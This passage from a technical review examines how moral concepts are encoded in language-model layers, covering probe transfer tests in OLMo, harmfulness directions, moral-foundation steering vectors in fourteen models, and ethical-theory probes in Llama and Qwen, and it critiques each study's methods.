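Reblitz-Richardson's better evidence for moral meaning is a transfer test on the finished OLMo-2 1B. The test trains the probe on three of the four types of context pair and scores it on the fourth. If the probe has only learned which words go with which label, it should do badly on the fourth type, where the contrasting words are mostly different.

Accuracy on the unseen type averaged 0.848 and ranged from 0.80 to 0.91. The average is almost as high as the 0.858 that a probe trained on all four types reached at layer 7. The word-count classifier scored only 0.598 on the same transfer test. On the role pairs, which have the lowest lexical floor, the probe still reached 0.81 without training on any of them.

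Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model infers moral valence from context, but the comparison with word counts slightly favours this conclusion. A trained language model gives similar vectors to words with similar meanings, so a probe that has learned to classify "humiliate" as bad may also classify "hurt" as bad, while a word-count classifier treats the two words as unrelated. Part of the gap between 0.848 and 0.598 could come from the model's information about individual words. A classifier trained on averages of the model's input embeddings would be a stronger baseline.

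The target pairs offer some evidence against that explanation. In the published examples, "hungry" and "shivering" mark the good deed, while "wealthy" marks the bad one. A probe that only told pleasant words from unpleasant ones would tend to get such pairs backwards. If the examples are typical, an accuracy of at least 0.80 on target pairs suggests the probe detects something about how the recipient fits the action.

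The transfer test also shows when this ability develops. At step 0, transfer accuracy was 0.55, close to chance. It reached 0.667 by step 2,000, 0.78 by step 5,000 and about 0.82 by step 9,000, and barely changed after that.

Moral words and moral context also differ in depth. By step 4,000, accuracy on the word-swap pairs averaged 0.94 across all 16 layers and was high even at layer 0, as expected with averaged vectors. For the context pairs, the best layer stayed between 8 and 10 once the signal had emerged. This is slightly past the halfway point, about as deep as the truth signal that survives negation in Llama-3.1-8B.

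Both sets use the same model, kind of probe and token position, but the context pairs are harder, and that alone could make their moral labels seem to be encoded in later layers. Still, the results show that a sentence's moral label is easiest to read in the middle layers of OLMo-2 1B when no single word reveals it.

### Harmful prompts in an untrained model

Reblitz-Richardson ran all of these tests alone, on small sets of English sentences and models from one family, and had not yet tried the context pairs on OLMo-3 7B. Maruyama and Pace studied the related concept of harmfulness in that model, using thousands of prompts instead of hundreds. Their technical report, *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, follows seven kinds of harmful request through 39 checkpoints, from the untrained network to the final instruction-tuned model. For each kind, they computed a concept vector from harmful and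 harmless prompts, always at layer 15, where the final model best separated the two.

The harmful prompts came from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The directions separated the two classes almost perfectly even in the untrained network. An untrained network has learned nothing about harm, so the directions must have relied on differences in wording.

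Maruyama and Pace then had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary. For some kinds of harm, AUROC in the early checkpoints fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy it stayed near 1, so something other than the replaced words still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. The untrained network scored near chance, and AUROC rose roughly steadily with training, only when the harmless prompts had the same structure as the harmful ones. When those harmless prompts were paraphrased, the misleadingly high early scores returned, because the two classes now differed in sentence structure.

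An untrained network is therefore a useful control for this literature, because it reveals shortcuts that a word-count classifier misses, such as punctuation and sentence form. The context pairs pass this test, since transfer accuracy at step 0 was close to chance. But Maruyama and Pace looked at only one layer, so their results can't confirm that moral context is best read from the middle layers.

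### Six foundations, six directions

The probes so far each separated two broad classes. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate word-swap probe for each of six moral foundations, with 32 pairs for training and 8 for testing. If some foundations needed more processing than others, their probes might succeed only in later layers.

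OLMo-2 1B shows no such pattern. At layer 0, care, fairness, liberty and authority all scored 1.0, while loyalty and sanctity scored 0.938. The lowest score at any layer was 0.875, for care at layer 1. But each score comes from only eight pairs, or 16 sentences, so 0.938 means one mistake and 0.875 means two. Even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 0.79, the lower end of its 95% confidence interval. The test could easily miss a real difference in depth between foundations.

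Despite their high accuracy, the probes at layer 0 also find less stable directions than those in later layers. Each probe has 2,048 weights and only 64 training sentences, so many different directions could classify those sentences correctly. Reblitz-Richardson retrained every probe on 200 random resamples of its training pairs and compared the new directions with the original using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. At layer 0 the average similarity was between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the foundation. From layer 6 onwards it was above 0.8, the chosen threshold for stability, with one marginal exception. This modest improvement is a reason to prefer middle or late layers when the direction itself matters, as it does for steering.

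The directions for different foundations were related but distinct. Their average cosine similarity was 0.26 at layer 7 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.27 across the layers. If the model had a single direction for wrongdoing, as a strong version of dyadic morality would suggest, the similarity would be close to 1. The directions also showed no sign of the split between individualizing and binding foundations, but with only six foundations the test could not have reached the usual significance threshold.

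To find out whether a similarity of 0.26 is high, Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral probes in the same way, for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average similarity was 0.013, so the moral directions share something that these do not. However, the similarity rose to 0.53 when six non-moral concepts were each contrasted with the same pool of neutral sentences. A shared comparison set can create a common direction by itself, which is why each moral sentence needs its own neutral partner.

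The shared moral component might still be emotional tone. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and says the missing control is a set of sentences that are emotional but not moral. The existing comparison is also uneven, because the foundations are six varieties of one thing, while tense, topic and sentiment have little in common. Six varieties of something non-moral, such as illness or bad weather, would make a fairer baseline.

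A test with different sentences raises a more serious doubt about what the directions represent. Reblitz-Richardson computed directions in OLMo-2 7B from 30 vignettes that psychologists had written and validated for the same foundations. At layer 12, the vignette and word-swap directions for the same foundation had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 to 0.21. Directions for different foundations within the word-swap set, computed by the same method, had an average similarity of 0.41 at layer 8. A "care" direction may therefore resemble "authority" from the same dataset more than it resembles "care" from another. Having only five vignettes per foundation would weaken the match, but there is some real agreement, since random directions would score close to zero. Still, steering with such a vector probably adds a good deal of the dataset's style along with the foundation.

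Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas that set two foundations against each other, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The measure was how much of a dilemma's direction lies in the plane formed by the directions of its two foundations:

S = ‖projection of the dilemma's direction onto the plane‖²

S is 1 if the direction lies entirely in that plane. On average it was 0.066 at layer 0 and 0.099 at layer 15. For planes formed by two unrelated foundations, it was 0.031 and 0.033 at the same layers. The link between a dilemma and its own foundations therefore strengthens somewhat with depth, but about 90% of each direction still lies outside the plane.

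### The noise test and its correction

Word-swap accuracy reaches its ceiling so early, and at so many layers, that it reveals little about later changes. Reblitz-Richardson therefore added a second measure, fragility. The probe trains on normal vectors, and then random noise goes into every coordinate of the test vectors, at standard deviations of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. The critical noise is the lowest level at which accuracy drops below 0.6. A layer where that never happens gets a score of 10. These are the results for the word-swap pairs in OLMo-2 1B:

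| Step | Average accuracy | Critical noise, early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.590 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4,000 | 0.941 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.943 | 7.2 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| 20,000 | 0.950 | 2.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 36,000 | 0.954 | 1.8 | 6.5 | 10.0 |

From step 4,000 onwards, accuracy hardly changes, but the early layers tolerate less and less noise while the late layers remain accurate at every noise level. The late layers seem to represent moral words much more robustly.

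Most of that difference comes from the size of the activations. Suppose that a sentence's vector lies at a distance m from the probe's boundary, on the correct side. Noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate also has standard deviation σ along the probe's direction, so the probability that the sentence stays on the correct side is

Φ(m/σ)

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If every sentence lies at the same distance, accuracy falls to 0.6 when σ is about 4m. Now imagine a later layer with exactly the same arrangement of sentences, but with every number eight times as large. The distance becomes 8m, so the critical noise is also eight times as large, even though the later layer separates the sentences no better.

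Activations in OLMo-2 1B grow about eightfold from the early layers to the late ones. With noise measured in raw units, Reblitz-Richardson found that late layers looked 7 to 15 times as robust as early ones. The table implies a ratio of 5.6, which may be too low because the late layers never failed within the tested range. After the noise was scaled to the typical activation size at each layer, late layers were only about twice as robust.

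Raw noise levels are still useful for comparing conditions at the same layer. Reblitz-Richardson took the checkpoint from step 1,000 and trained it further on one of three texts: fables and fairy tales, repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or works by Darwin as a non-moral control. Accuracy was between 0.74 and 0.75 in all three cases. Average critical noise was 7.4 after the fables, 6.9 after Darwin and 5.6 after the repeated statements, which seem to have produced the least robust encoding. However, the experiment was small, and further training can also change the size of the activations.

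The correction also removed other apparent findings. In OLMoE-1B-7B, a model that sends each token through only 8 of the 64 small subnetworks in each layer, the foundation probes had seemed 2.3 times as fragile as in OLMo-2 1B. With scaled noise, Reblitz-Richardson found a ratio of only 1.2, though the true ratio could be higher because OLMo-2 had reached the top of the noise range.

### Where disturbing the model has the most effect

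All of these measures describe what a probe can read. In an appendix, Reblitz-Richardson also tested which layer of OLMo-3 7B is most sensitive to interference. *DeepSteer* (2026), the toolkit Reblitz-Richardson wrote for these experiments, turns each moral sentence into a question and scores how likely the model is to give the expected answer. It then adds random noise at one layer and measures how far the score drops. The drop is called the indirect effect, and the layer with the largest drop is called the causal peak.

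| Training step | Causal peak | Best probe layer | Average indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 705,000 | 5 | 19 | 7.84 |
| 1,414,000 | 0 | 10 | 7.95 |

At the end of training, noise did the most damage at layer 0, while the best probe was at layer 10 of 32. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the model stores moral information in the middle layers and uses it in the early ones, and describes the two peaks as at opposite ends of the network. But layer 10 is only about a third of the way through, and it is hard to see how layer 0 could use information that the model computes later.

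A simpler explanation is that noise at layer 0 disrupts processing in every later layer. If the noise obscures which words the model received, the model will fail at any question, moral or not. Reblitz-Richardson calls the test exploratory and uncontrolled, and notes that the result is not specific to morality. Running the same test on factual questions would show whether moral answers are unusually sensitive to early noise.

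The amount of noise may also favour the early layers. The example in the *DeepSteer* documentation uses a standard deviation of 3.0 at every layer. In OLMo-2 1B, that would be about 23 times the typical activation in the early layers but only 3 times in the late ones. If the test on OLMo-3 7B also used a fixed amount, and that model's activations grow similarly from layer to layer, the test would probably show an early peak even if every layer mattered equally. Reblitz-Richardson warns that the method is sensitive to the size of the intervention.

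The probe peak is also uncertain, because it changes with the random seed. The value given for step 705,000 comes from a probe on the checkpoint at step 668,000. The probe also used the word-swap pairs, which are easy to read at almost every layer. Repeating the comparison with the context pairs, whose best layers are better defined, would be a stronger test.

Deleting a single direction, by contrast, had a more selective effect at later layers. In OLMo-2 7B, Reblitz-Richardson deleted one foundation's direction from the residual stream at a single layer and checked whether this hurt the model more on text about that foundation than on text about the others. The difference grew from 0.12 at layer 4 to 0.32 at layer 14, the last layer tested. This deletion leaves most of the vector intact, so it doesn't scramble the whole sentence as noise does. Adding a foundation's direction also affected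 that foundation more than the others, and the gap widened at higher strengths. Neither experiment included random directions for comparison, and the largest steering effects came at strengths that push the model well outside its normal range. The results still give a reason to doubt that layer 0 is the best place to intervene.

A harm direction can classify prompts accurately without steering the model reliably. When Maruyama and Pace added directions from the earliest checkpoints to the final instruction-tuned model, the output often became incoherent. Normalising the vectors did not make control over refusals reliable, although the same directions had separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly in the original test. Directions from about step 100,000 onwards had more predictable effects, and those from after instruction tuning worked best. Some of the early vectors may have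 failed because the model's internal directions changed during training, so the vectors no longer meant the same thing.

Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, in *Decoded but Unused*, report that the moral framing of an event is readable in a pretrained model but affects the model's moral judgements only after instruction tuning. Reblitz-Richardson studied only base models, so the layers that matter for moral behaviour in a chat model could be different.

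## Moral foundations in fourteen models: three measures, three depths

The OLMo results come mostly from base models, but Yu and colleagues studied seven models in both base and instruction-tuned versions: Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mistral-7B. They looked for five moral foundations, and the three measures they used pointed to different layers. An earlier version of their paper covered only the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

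### Moral wrongs and bad manners

The vectors start from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, short scenarios that psychologists wrote to illustrate one foundation each. GPT-5 mini generated more in the same style until there were about 200 per foundation, and human experts reviewed them. In a typical care scenario, a girl smirks when a stranger drops a phone on the train. For this kind of emotional harm, the prompt excluded physical harm, authority roles and group loyalties, which would have brought in other foundations. It also spread the scenarios over ten everyday settings to make the vector less likely to encode a setting such as public transport.

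As a check, 39 participants rated on a five-point scale how wrong the behaviour in the scenarios was. The original scenarios averaged 3.45 and the generated ones 3.31, close enough to pass a formal equivalence test, so the two sets seem about equally serious. But the participants did not classify the scenarios by foundation, so the study relies on its expert reviewers for that.

The control set contains about 200 breaches of social convention, such as (to invent one) wearing slippers to a wedding. Yu and colleagues took the idea from Social Domain Theory, which holds that people distinguish moral rules from mere conventions. The care vector is the average last-token vector over care violations minus the average over breaches of convention. This contrast is stricter than the one in the OLMo word-swap pairs, which used neutral comparison sentences. People disapprove of both kinds of violation,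 so general disapproval should cancel out. But mocking a stranger is more serious and upsetting than wearing slippers to a wedding, and the vector may reflect that difference in seriousness or emotional tone.

Hopp, Amir and colleagues (2023) used the same contrast in a brain-imaging study, *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation*, comparing judgments about moral foundations with judgments about conventional norms. The moral judgments reliably engaged areas associated with thinking about other people's minds, but each foundation also had its own distributed pattern of activity. This is at least a human precedent for expecting both a shared moral component and separate foundations in language models.

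The example scenarios for care all describe someone behaving badly. A "care" vector built from such scenarios points towards the model's state after processing text about cruelty, which may not be the same as its state when it treats kindness as important.

### Separation on Reddit grows towards the output

To test the vectors on ordinary writing, Yu and colleagues used a collection of about 61,000 Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. They kept only posts with a single, high-confidence label. They ran each post through the model without its label and scored it as v·h(ℓ), the component of the post's last-token vector along the foundation's direction. They then measured how far the scores of, say, care posts were from those of non-moral posts, and made the distance negative if the care posts scored lower.

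In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, separation stayed low to moderate up to layer 24 and rose sharply in layers 28 to 31, the last four of its 32 layers (numbered from 0). In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all five foundations separated best at layer 27, the last of 28.

These layer-by-layer results come from the earlier version, which used raw distances. Like the noise tolerance in OLMo, raw distances grow as the residual stream grows. The current version divides them by the standard deviation to remove this effect. Separation in Llama still emerges mainly in the final layers, so scale alone does not explain the late rise.

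Yu and colleagues suggest that foundation signals become ready to influence the output in these layers. But near the output, the last token's vector mostly serves to predict the next word, and a post about cruelty is likely to continue differently from a post about bicycle repair. The late separation could reflect those predictions more than any judgment about the post.

Other researchers who trained probes found the moral signal in earlier layers. In *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models*, Karami, Zandi and Hatami (2025) could best tell foundations apart in the middle layers of several mid-sized models. Activations in the same layers predicted how wrong people judged an action to be, and most closely resembled patterns in the posterior cingulate cortex, a region near the back of the brain. In *The Straight and Narrow*, Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), who also tried to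 manipulate the foundations, probed across languages and found shared moral representations in the middle layers.

The two results can both be right, because separation can keep growing after a probe's accuracy has reached its ceiling. Yu's test is also harder, because it applies vectors built from one-sentence scenarios to Reddit posts without refitting them. The late peak may partly show where that transfer works best.

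The transfer worked better for some foundations than for others. In Llama, fairness posts separated only weakly from non-moral ones, and sometimes in the wrong direction. The earlier version also compared foundations with each other, using vectors such as care minus loyalty. In Llama, the distances between fairness, loyalty and authority posts were only 0.007 to 0.101, while care and sanctity were 1.182 apart. In Qwen, fairness was again much closer to authority and loyalty than to care. Neither pattern matches the theory's grouping of care with fairness, and Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of that grouping in OLMo either.

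Yu and colleagues propose that instruction tuning merged the three foundations in Llama because it rewards avoiding bias, obeying instructions and being helpful together. A more mundane explanation is that the fairness, loyalty and authority vectors did not transfer to the Reddit posts. A vector unrelated to the posts would produce a distance near zero.

### Sparse features peak in the middle of Llama and at two depths in Qwen

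Yu and colleagues used existing sparse autoencoders for every fourth layer of the two models, from layer 3 to layer 27. Each autoencoder has about 131,000 features, of which 64 are active for any token. At each of these layers, the researchers found the three features whose directions had the highest cosine similarity to a foundation's vector and averaged those similarities.

With so many features, even a meaningless vector will slightly resemble one of them by chance. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, but the best match among 131,000 random directions would reach about 0.07. The researchers therefore compared their results with a random baseline. All five foundations exceeded it at every Llama layer tested and peaked at layer 15, a relative depth of 0.47. Layers 12 to 14 and 16 to 18 had no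 autoencoders, so the true peak could be a few layers earlier or later.

Qwen's alignment peaked at layer 3, dipped in layers 7 to 15, and peaked again at layer 23. Some of the early alignment seems to come from subject matter. One feature that matched the authority vector at layer 3 responds to mentions of governments and national leaders, which a model can recognise from a few words.

The features' labels are also somewhat unreliable. GPT-5.1 proposed them from the texts that activated each feature most, and human reviewers corrected about 8%. Some fit well, such as a care feature at layer 15 of Llama that responds to descriptions of atrocities. But one of Llama's "authority" features responds to mentions of assistants, including an "assistant professor", and a "fairness" feature responds to discussions of the quality of medical evidence. Evidently, a feature can point in a similar direction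 to a moral vector without having much to do with morality.

### Most of the steering layers lie at or before the middle

For the third measure, Yu and colleagues steered each model and had it answer the MFQ-2, a psychological questionnaire whose statements people rate from 1 to 5. They scored each answer by the average rating implied by the model's probabilities for the five options:

score = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + 4·p(4) + 5·p(5)

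They added each foundation's vector at every layer in turn, at strengths from −20% to +20% of the typical size of the residual stream, and fitted a straight line to the change in score. The best layer for a foundation was the one with the steepest upward slope per unit of added vector, provided that its line explained at least 90% of the variation in the score and had a p-value of at most 0.05. The p-value condition excludes nothing, because with seven strengths a line that explains 90% of the variation already has a p-value of about 0.001.

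The researchers list one selected layer for each of eleven models, alongside a test of side effects. Dividing by the number of layers in each model's published architecture gives these relative depths:

| Model | Layers in total | Base: steering layer (relative depth) | Instruction-tuned: steering layer (relative depth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 14 (0.44) | 14 (0.44) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | not listed | 28 (0.35) |
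| Mistral-7B | 32 | 31 (0.97) | 11 (0.34) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18 (0.64) | 3 (0.11) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 25 (0.52) | 15 (0.31) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | not listed | 32 (0.50) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | not listed | 24 (0.50) |

These numbers seem to conflict with the paper's statement that selected layers "consistently fall in the mid-to-late layer range". None of the listed steering layers for the seven instruction-tuned models is past the halfway point, and the one for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is close to the input. But the rule selects a separate layer for each foundation, and the list gives only one per model, so the layers for other foundations may be later.

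Here are the results of all three measures for the two models with the most detail:

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Widest separation on Reddit | 28–31 (0.88–0.97) | 27 (0.96) |
| Best match with sparse features | 15 (0.47) | 3 and 23 (0.11 and 0.82) |
| Listed steering layer | 14 (0.44) | 3 (0.11) |

The steering layer is far from the layer of widest separation in both models. The earlier version of the paper described steering at "a small set of upper layers" because separation was strong there, but the full sweep suggests that this would have missed the best layers. Sparse features were a better guide, although two models are too few to rule out coincidence. In Qwen, a researcher would also have had to know which of the two peaks to choose.

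How well a foundation separated was also a poor predictor of how strongly it responded to steering. In the earlier version's results, fairness separated poorly on Reddit text in Llama but had the second-steepest steering slope of the five foundations. In Qwen, authority separated almost as well as care but responded least to steering.

### How the unit of strength can change the best layer

Yu and colleagues express steering strength in two ways. The absolute strength α is the length of the added vector. The relative strength ρ is α divided by r, the average length of the residual stream vectors at that layer, which they measured on 10,000 web documents.

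The slopes differ by the same factor:

slope per relative strength = slope per absolute strength × r

In this invented model, the researcher adds a vector of 10% relative strength at each of three layers and records the rise in the questionnaire score.

| Layer | Stream size r | Size of added vector | Rise in score | Slope per absolute strength | Slope per relative strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
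| 3 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 1.0 |
| 14 | 30 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 2.5 |
| 28 | 100 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 3.0 |

In these three experiments, layer 3 is the best place to steer when the layers are ranked by absolute strength, but it is the worst when they are ranked by relative strength, and layer 28 is the best.

Yu and colleagues select layers by absolute strength, arguing that relative strength would favour deep layers because the stream is larger there. That is true, but by the same equation, absolute strength favours early layers because the stream is smaller there. They report that without their quality filter, the rule would have chosen layer 0 or 1 for some foundations. They attribute this to noisy slopes over the narrow range of strengths in those layers, but the range is narrow because the stream is small.

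Relative strength seems the better unit for comparing how easily different layers can be influenced. Every attention module and MLP in these models rescales the stream to a standard size before processing it, so the effect of an added vector on the next component's input depends on how large the vector is relative to the stream. The argument for the absolute unit is that an added vector stays in the stream, so a vector of size 5 contributes equally to the final sum wherever it was added, unless later layers amplify or cancel it.

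The choice may explain why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has such an early steering layer. The earlier version used α up to 100 for Qwen but only up to 2 for Llama, because Qwen's activations are much larger. If they grow mostly in the later layers, dividing by r would give layer 3 a large advantage. A plot of both slopes at every layer would show whether the middle layers overtake layer 3.

### What instruction tuning changes

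Four models have a listed layer for both the base and instruction-tuned versions. In Llama-3.1-8B, it is layer 14 in both. In the other three, the instruction-tuned version's layer is earlier, by 10 layers in Qwen2.5-14B, 15 in Qwen2.5-7B and 20 in Mistral-7B. Instruction tuning may let moral information affect answers at an earlier stage, but the selected layer could also move because the residual stream grows differently, or because two layers have such similar slopes that a small change switches which one is selected.

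Mistral's base model is a special case because layer 31 is its last, so no attention module or MLP processes the vector added there. The vector can only raise or lower the scores of possible next tokens, in nearly the same pattern for every question. Steering at this layer may therefore shift the model's preference for the digit 5 over the digit 1 without involving its handling of moral content.

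Konrad and colleagues found that moral framing affects a model's judgments only after instruction tuning. At the same layer, the model's internal direction for the framing aligned 8.4 times as strongly with its direction for the judgment after tuning as before. Yet Yu and colleagues could steer all their base models, which had not been instruction-tuned.

Yu's study manipulates a moral foundation, while Konrad's manipulates the framing of one event. Yu's result shows that an added vector can affect the base model's answer through some pathway, and Konrad's suggests that ordinary moral framing does not affect the answer through that pathway until after tuning.

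Steering shifts some foundations less than others. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding a vector of length 1 raised the care score by 0.239 points on the five-point scale, fairness by 0.191 and sanctity by 0.187, but loyalty by only 0.081 and authority by 0.041. Yu and colleagues call this resistance "alignment inertia". They suggest that training a model to follow instructions and be helpful makes authority and loyalty part of what it treats as normal conduct. Subtracting the average for breaches of convention would then remove much of what distinguishes those two foundations.

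To test whether the signal was still there, they combined the ten sparse features that best matched each foundation into a single vector and steered with it. The combined vector had a steeper slope than the original in 17 of the 20 combinations of four models and five foundations, and in Llama it recovered much of the missing effect for loyalty and authority. The researchers conclude that tuning hid these foundations but did not erase them. However, the combined vector also disrupted Llama more, lowering its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by about 3.4 percentage points at 20% relative strength, compared with at most 0.6 for the original vector. Some of the extra effect may come from features only loosely connected to the foundation, such as the one for assistants.

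### The linear responses and the cost to general knowledge

At least one layer passed the quality filter in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, but this result is easy to achieve. Almost any smooth response looks like a straight line over a small enough range. A random vector would be about as likely to raise a score as to lower it at any given layer, so with 28 or more layers, at least one would almost certainly show an upward slope. The differences in slope between foundations are more informative than the count, and slopes for random vectors at the same layers would be a useful baseline.

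Steering had mostly small side effects. Yu and colleagues gave eleven steered models 2,000 MMLU questions. Within the main range of ±20% relative strength, no model lost more than 2.25 percentage points of accuracy, and nine lost less than 1. At 40%, the largest losses were 5.20 points in the Qwen2.5-7B base model and 4.65 in the Mistral base model.

The researchers conclude that instruction-tuned models withstand steering better than base models. But in three of the four pairs they steered the two versions at different layers, which could explain the difference. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, they steered the base version at layer 18 and the tuned version at layer 3. In Llama-3.1-8B, the only pair steered at the same layer, the tuned model withstood steering less well, losing up to 2.85 points while the base model lost up to 0.65.

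One score in this test casts doubt on the scoring method. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct scored 26.45% without steering on four-option questions, where guessing gets 25%, while its base version scored 76.25%. Tuning can hardly have removed all of that ability, so the probabilities of the letters A to D at one position must be a poor measure of it. Steering also can't lower a score much when it is already near chance. Yu and colleagues scored the questionnaire from option probabilities in the same way, and the two combinations that failed the quality filter, care and authority, both come from this model.

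### One token, one questionnaire

Reading probabilities at a single token makes the results exactly repeatable, but the score can change even if the model's most likely answer stays the same. Suppose a model gives the ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25, for an average of 3.70. If steering changes these to 0.02, 0.06, 0.17, 0.42 and 0.33, the average rises by 0.28 to 3.98. This is more than the effect of a vector of length 1 on care in Llama, but the most likely answer is still 4. The score also doesn't show whether steering would change the model's advice or how it writes about a moral problem.

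The researchers also add the vector only at the final position of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Attention brings in the content of the question from earlier positions, which the steering doesn't change. The experiment therefore finds the layers where a vector can influence the choice of rating. Steering the whole prompt could change how the model interprets the question, and a different layer might work best for that.

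Another weakness is that the same questionnaire is used to choose the layer and to measure the effect. The best of 32 slopes will tend to look better than it would on new questions, because quirks of the MFQ-2 statements or the answer format can affect which layer scores best. Choosing the layer on half of the statements and reporting the effect on the other half would give a fairer estimate.

Yu and colleagues ran one test on questions outside the MFQ-2. They kept the layers they had chosen with the MFQ-2 and steered with a vector that contrasts foundations with one another and points towards care. The models then answered a questionnaire from Schwartz's theory of values, a separate account of what people consider important in life. Steering towards care should raise concern for all people (universalism) and for those close by (benevolence), and lower tradition and conformity. Across the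 14 models, 43 of 56 changes went in the predicted direction, and in eight models all four values did. On a question about political ideology, only four models shifted towards the liberal end as predicted.

This is better evidence that the vectors carry moral content than the 68 linear responses, because the questions weren't used to choose the layers. The effects vary widely, though. At 20% relative strength, the slope for universalism implies a rise of about 0.18 points in the Qwen2.5-7B base model and 0.008 in its instruction-tuned version. If the tuned model was steered at layer 3, as in the MMLU test, that layer was a poor choice, even though it ranked first under the absolute measure. Mistral's base model, whose listed layer is the last one, moved in the wrong direction on every outcome.

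## Ethical theories in two large models: readable layers and steerable layers

Yu and colleagues measured steering by a single token, the rating a model gave on a questionnaire. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, studied whole passages of moral reasoning in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They looked for the layers where a model's mix of ethical theories is most readable, then tried to change that mix by steering. In Llama, the theories are most readable at layer 63. The largest steering estimate is at layer 6, but it comes from a test that did not run the model, so these two numbers don't establish that the readable and steerable layers are far apart.

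### Dividing 100 points among five theories

The 1,200 scenarios come in equal numbers from three datasets. Moral Stories asks which of two actions is morally better, ETHICS asks for judgments such as whether an excuse is reasonable, and Social Chemistry 101 asks for a rating of everyday behaviour on a five-point scale. The prompt makes the model reason in four steps: identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, look at the situation from several perspectives, and reach a judgment. A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, then reads each step and divides 100 points among five theories:

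- Kantian deontology, which judges an act by duties and rules
- act utilitarianism, which judges it by the total benefit and harm it causes
- Aristotelian virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do
- Scanlonian contractualism, which looks for principles that nobody could reasonably reject
- Gauthierian contractarianism, which looks for rules that self-interested people would agree to in a bargain

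In one scenario, a famous singer says that all fans should always get half-price tickets. Llama's first step addressed whether the discount would be fair and sustainable. The scoring model gave that step 40 points for utilitarianism, 20 for virtue ethics, 15 each for contractualism and contractarianism, and 10 for deontology.

Many divisions are more even than this. The leading theory at each step averages only 24 to 29 points, and an equal split would give each theory 20. Huang and colleagues call the theory with the most points dominant and define drift as the share of the three transitions between steps where the dominant theory changes. Drift is 55% to 58%, depending on the model. But a shift of one or two points can change which theory is dominant. For example, the scoring model divided one of GPT-5's steps 33/34/33/0/0, which counts as utilitarian.

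To check the scoring model, three human annotators divided the points for a sample of steps themselves. The average cosine similarity between their divisions and the model's was 0.859. Cosine similarity tends to be high when every number is positive and most are similar. For example, giving all five theories 20 points would produce a similarity of 0.89 with the division for the singer. The human check therefore provides little evidence about whether the scoring model can distinguish the theories.

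### Measuring the error with KL divergence

The probes differ from those in earlier sections because they predict a whole division instead of a yes or no. For 500 of the scenarios, Huang and colleagues saved the vector h at the last token of each reasoning step, at every layer. They trained one probe per layer on 350 scenarios, using 75 more for validation and 75 for testing:

predicted shares = softmax(Wh + b)

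Here W and b turn the vector into five scores, and softmax turns those scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The error measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If y is the scoring model's share for a theory and p is the probe's prediction, then

KL = sum over the five theories of y × ln(y/p)

KL is 0 for a perfect prediction and grows as the prediction gets worse. The table gives the KL for two predictions in the singer example, an equal guess and an invented prediction that is closer.

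| Theory | Actual share | Equal guess | Contribution to KL | Closer prediction | Contribution to KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.069 | 0.15 | −0.041 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.277 | 0.32 | 0.089 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Contractualism | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.043 | 0.18 | −0.027 |
| Contractarianism | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.043 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.122 | 1 | 0.021 |

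A single theory can contribute a negative amount, but the total is never below 0. Underestimating the large utilitarian share adds the most to the total, because each theory's term is weighted by its actual share.

### The best reading layers have many near ties

Llama's best probe was at layer 63 of 81 and Qwen's at layer 17 of 81. Both models have 80 layers, so the count of 81 presumably includes the input embeddings. The baseline in the table always predicts the average division in the training data, without using the activations.

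| Model | Best layer | Relative depth | KL of best probe | KL of baseline | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63 | 0.78 | 0.123 | 0.159 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17 | 0.21 | 0.137 | 0.165 | 17% |

The activations contain some information about the mix of theories, but more than three quarters of the baseline error remains. The best probes picked the dominant theory correctly for 43% of first steps in both models, rising to 63% of fourth steps in Llama and 67% in Qwen.

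The baseline is also easy to beat, because it doesn't use the text. The probe uses the model's state just after the model has written a step, and that step may well contain words like "duty" or "consequences". Without a baseline that uses only the words in each step, it is hard to tell whether the probes detect a style of moral reasoning or its vocabulary.

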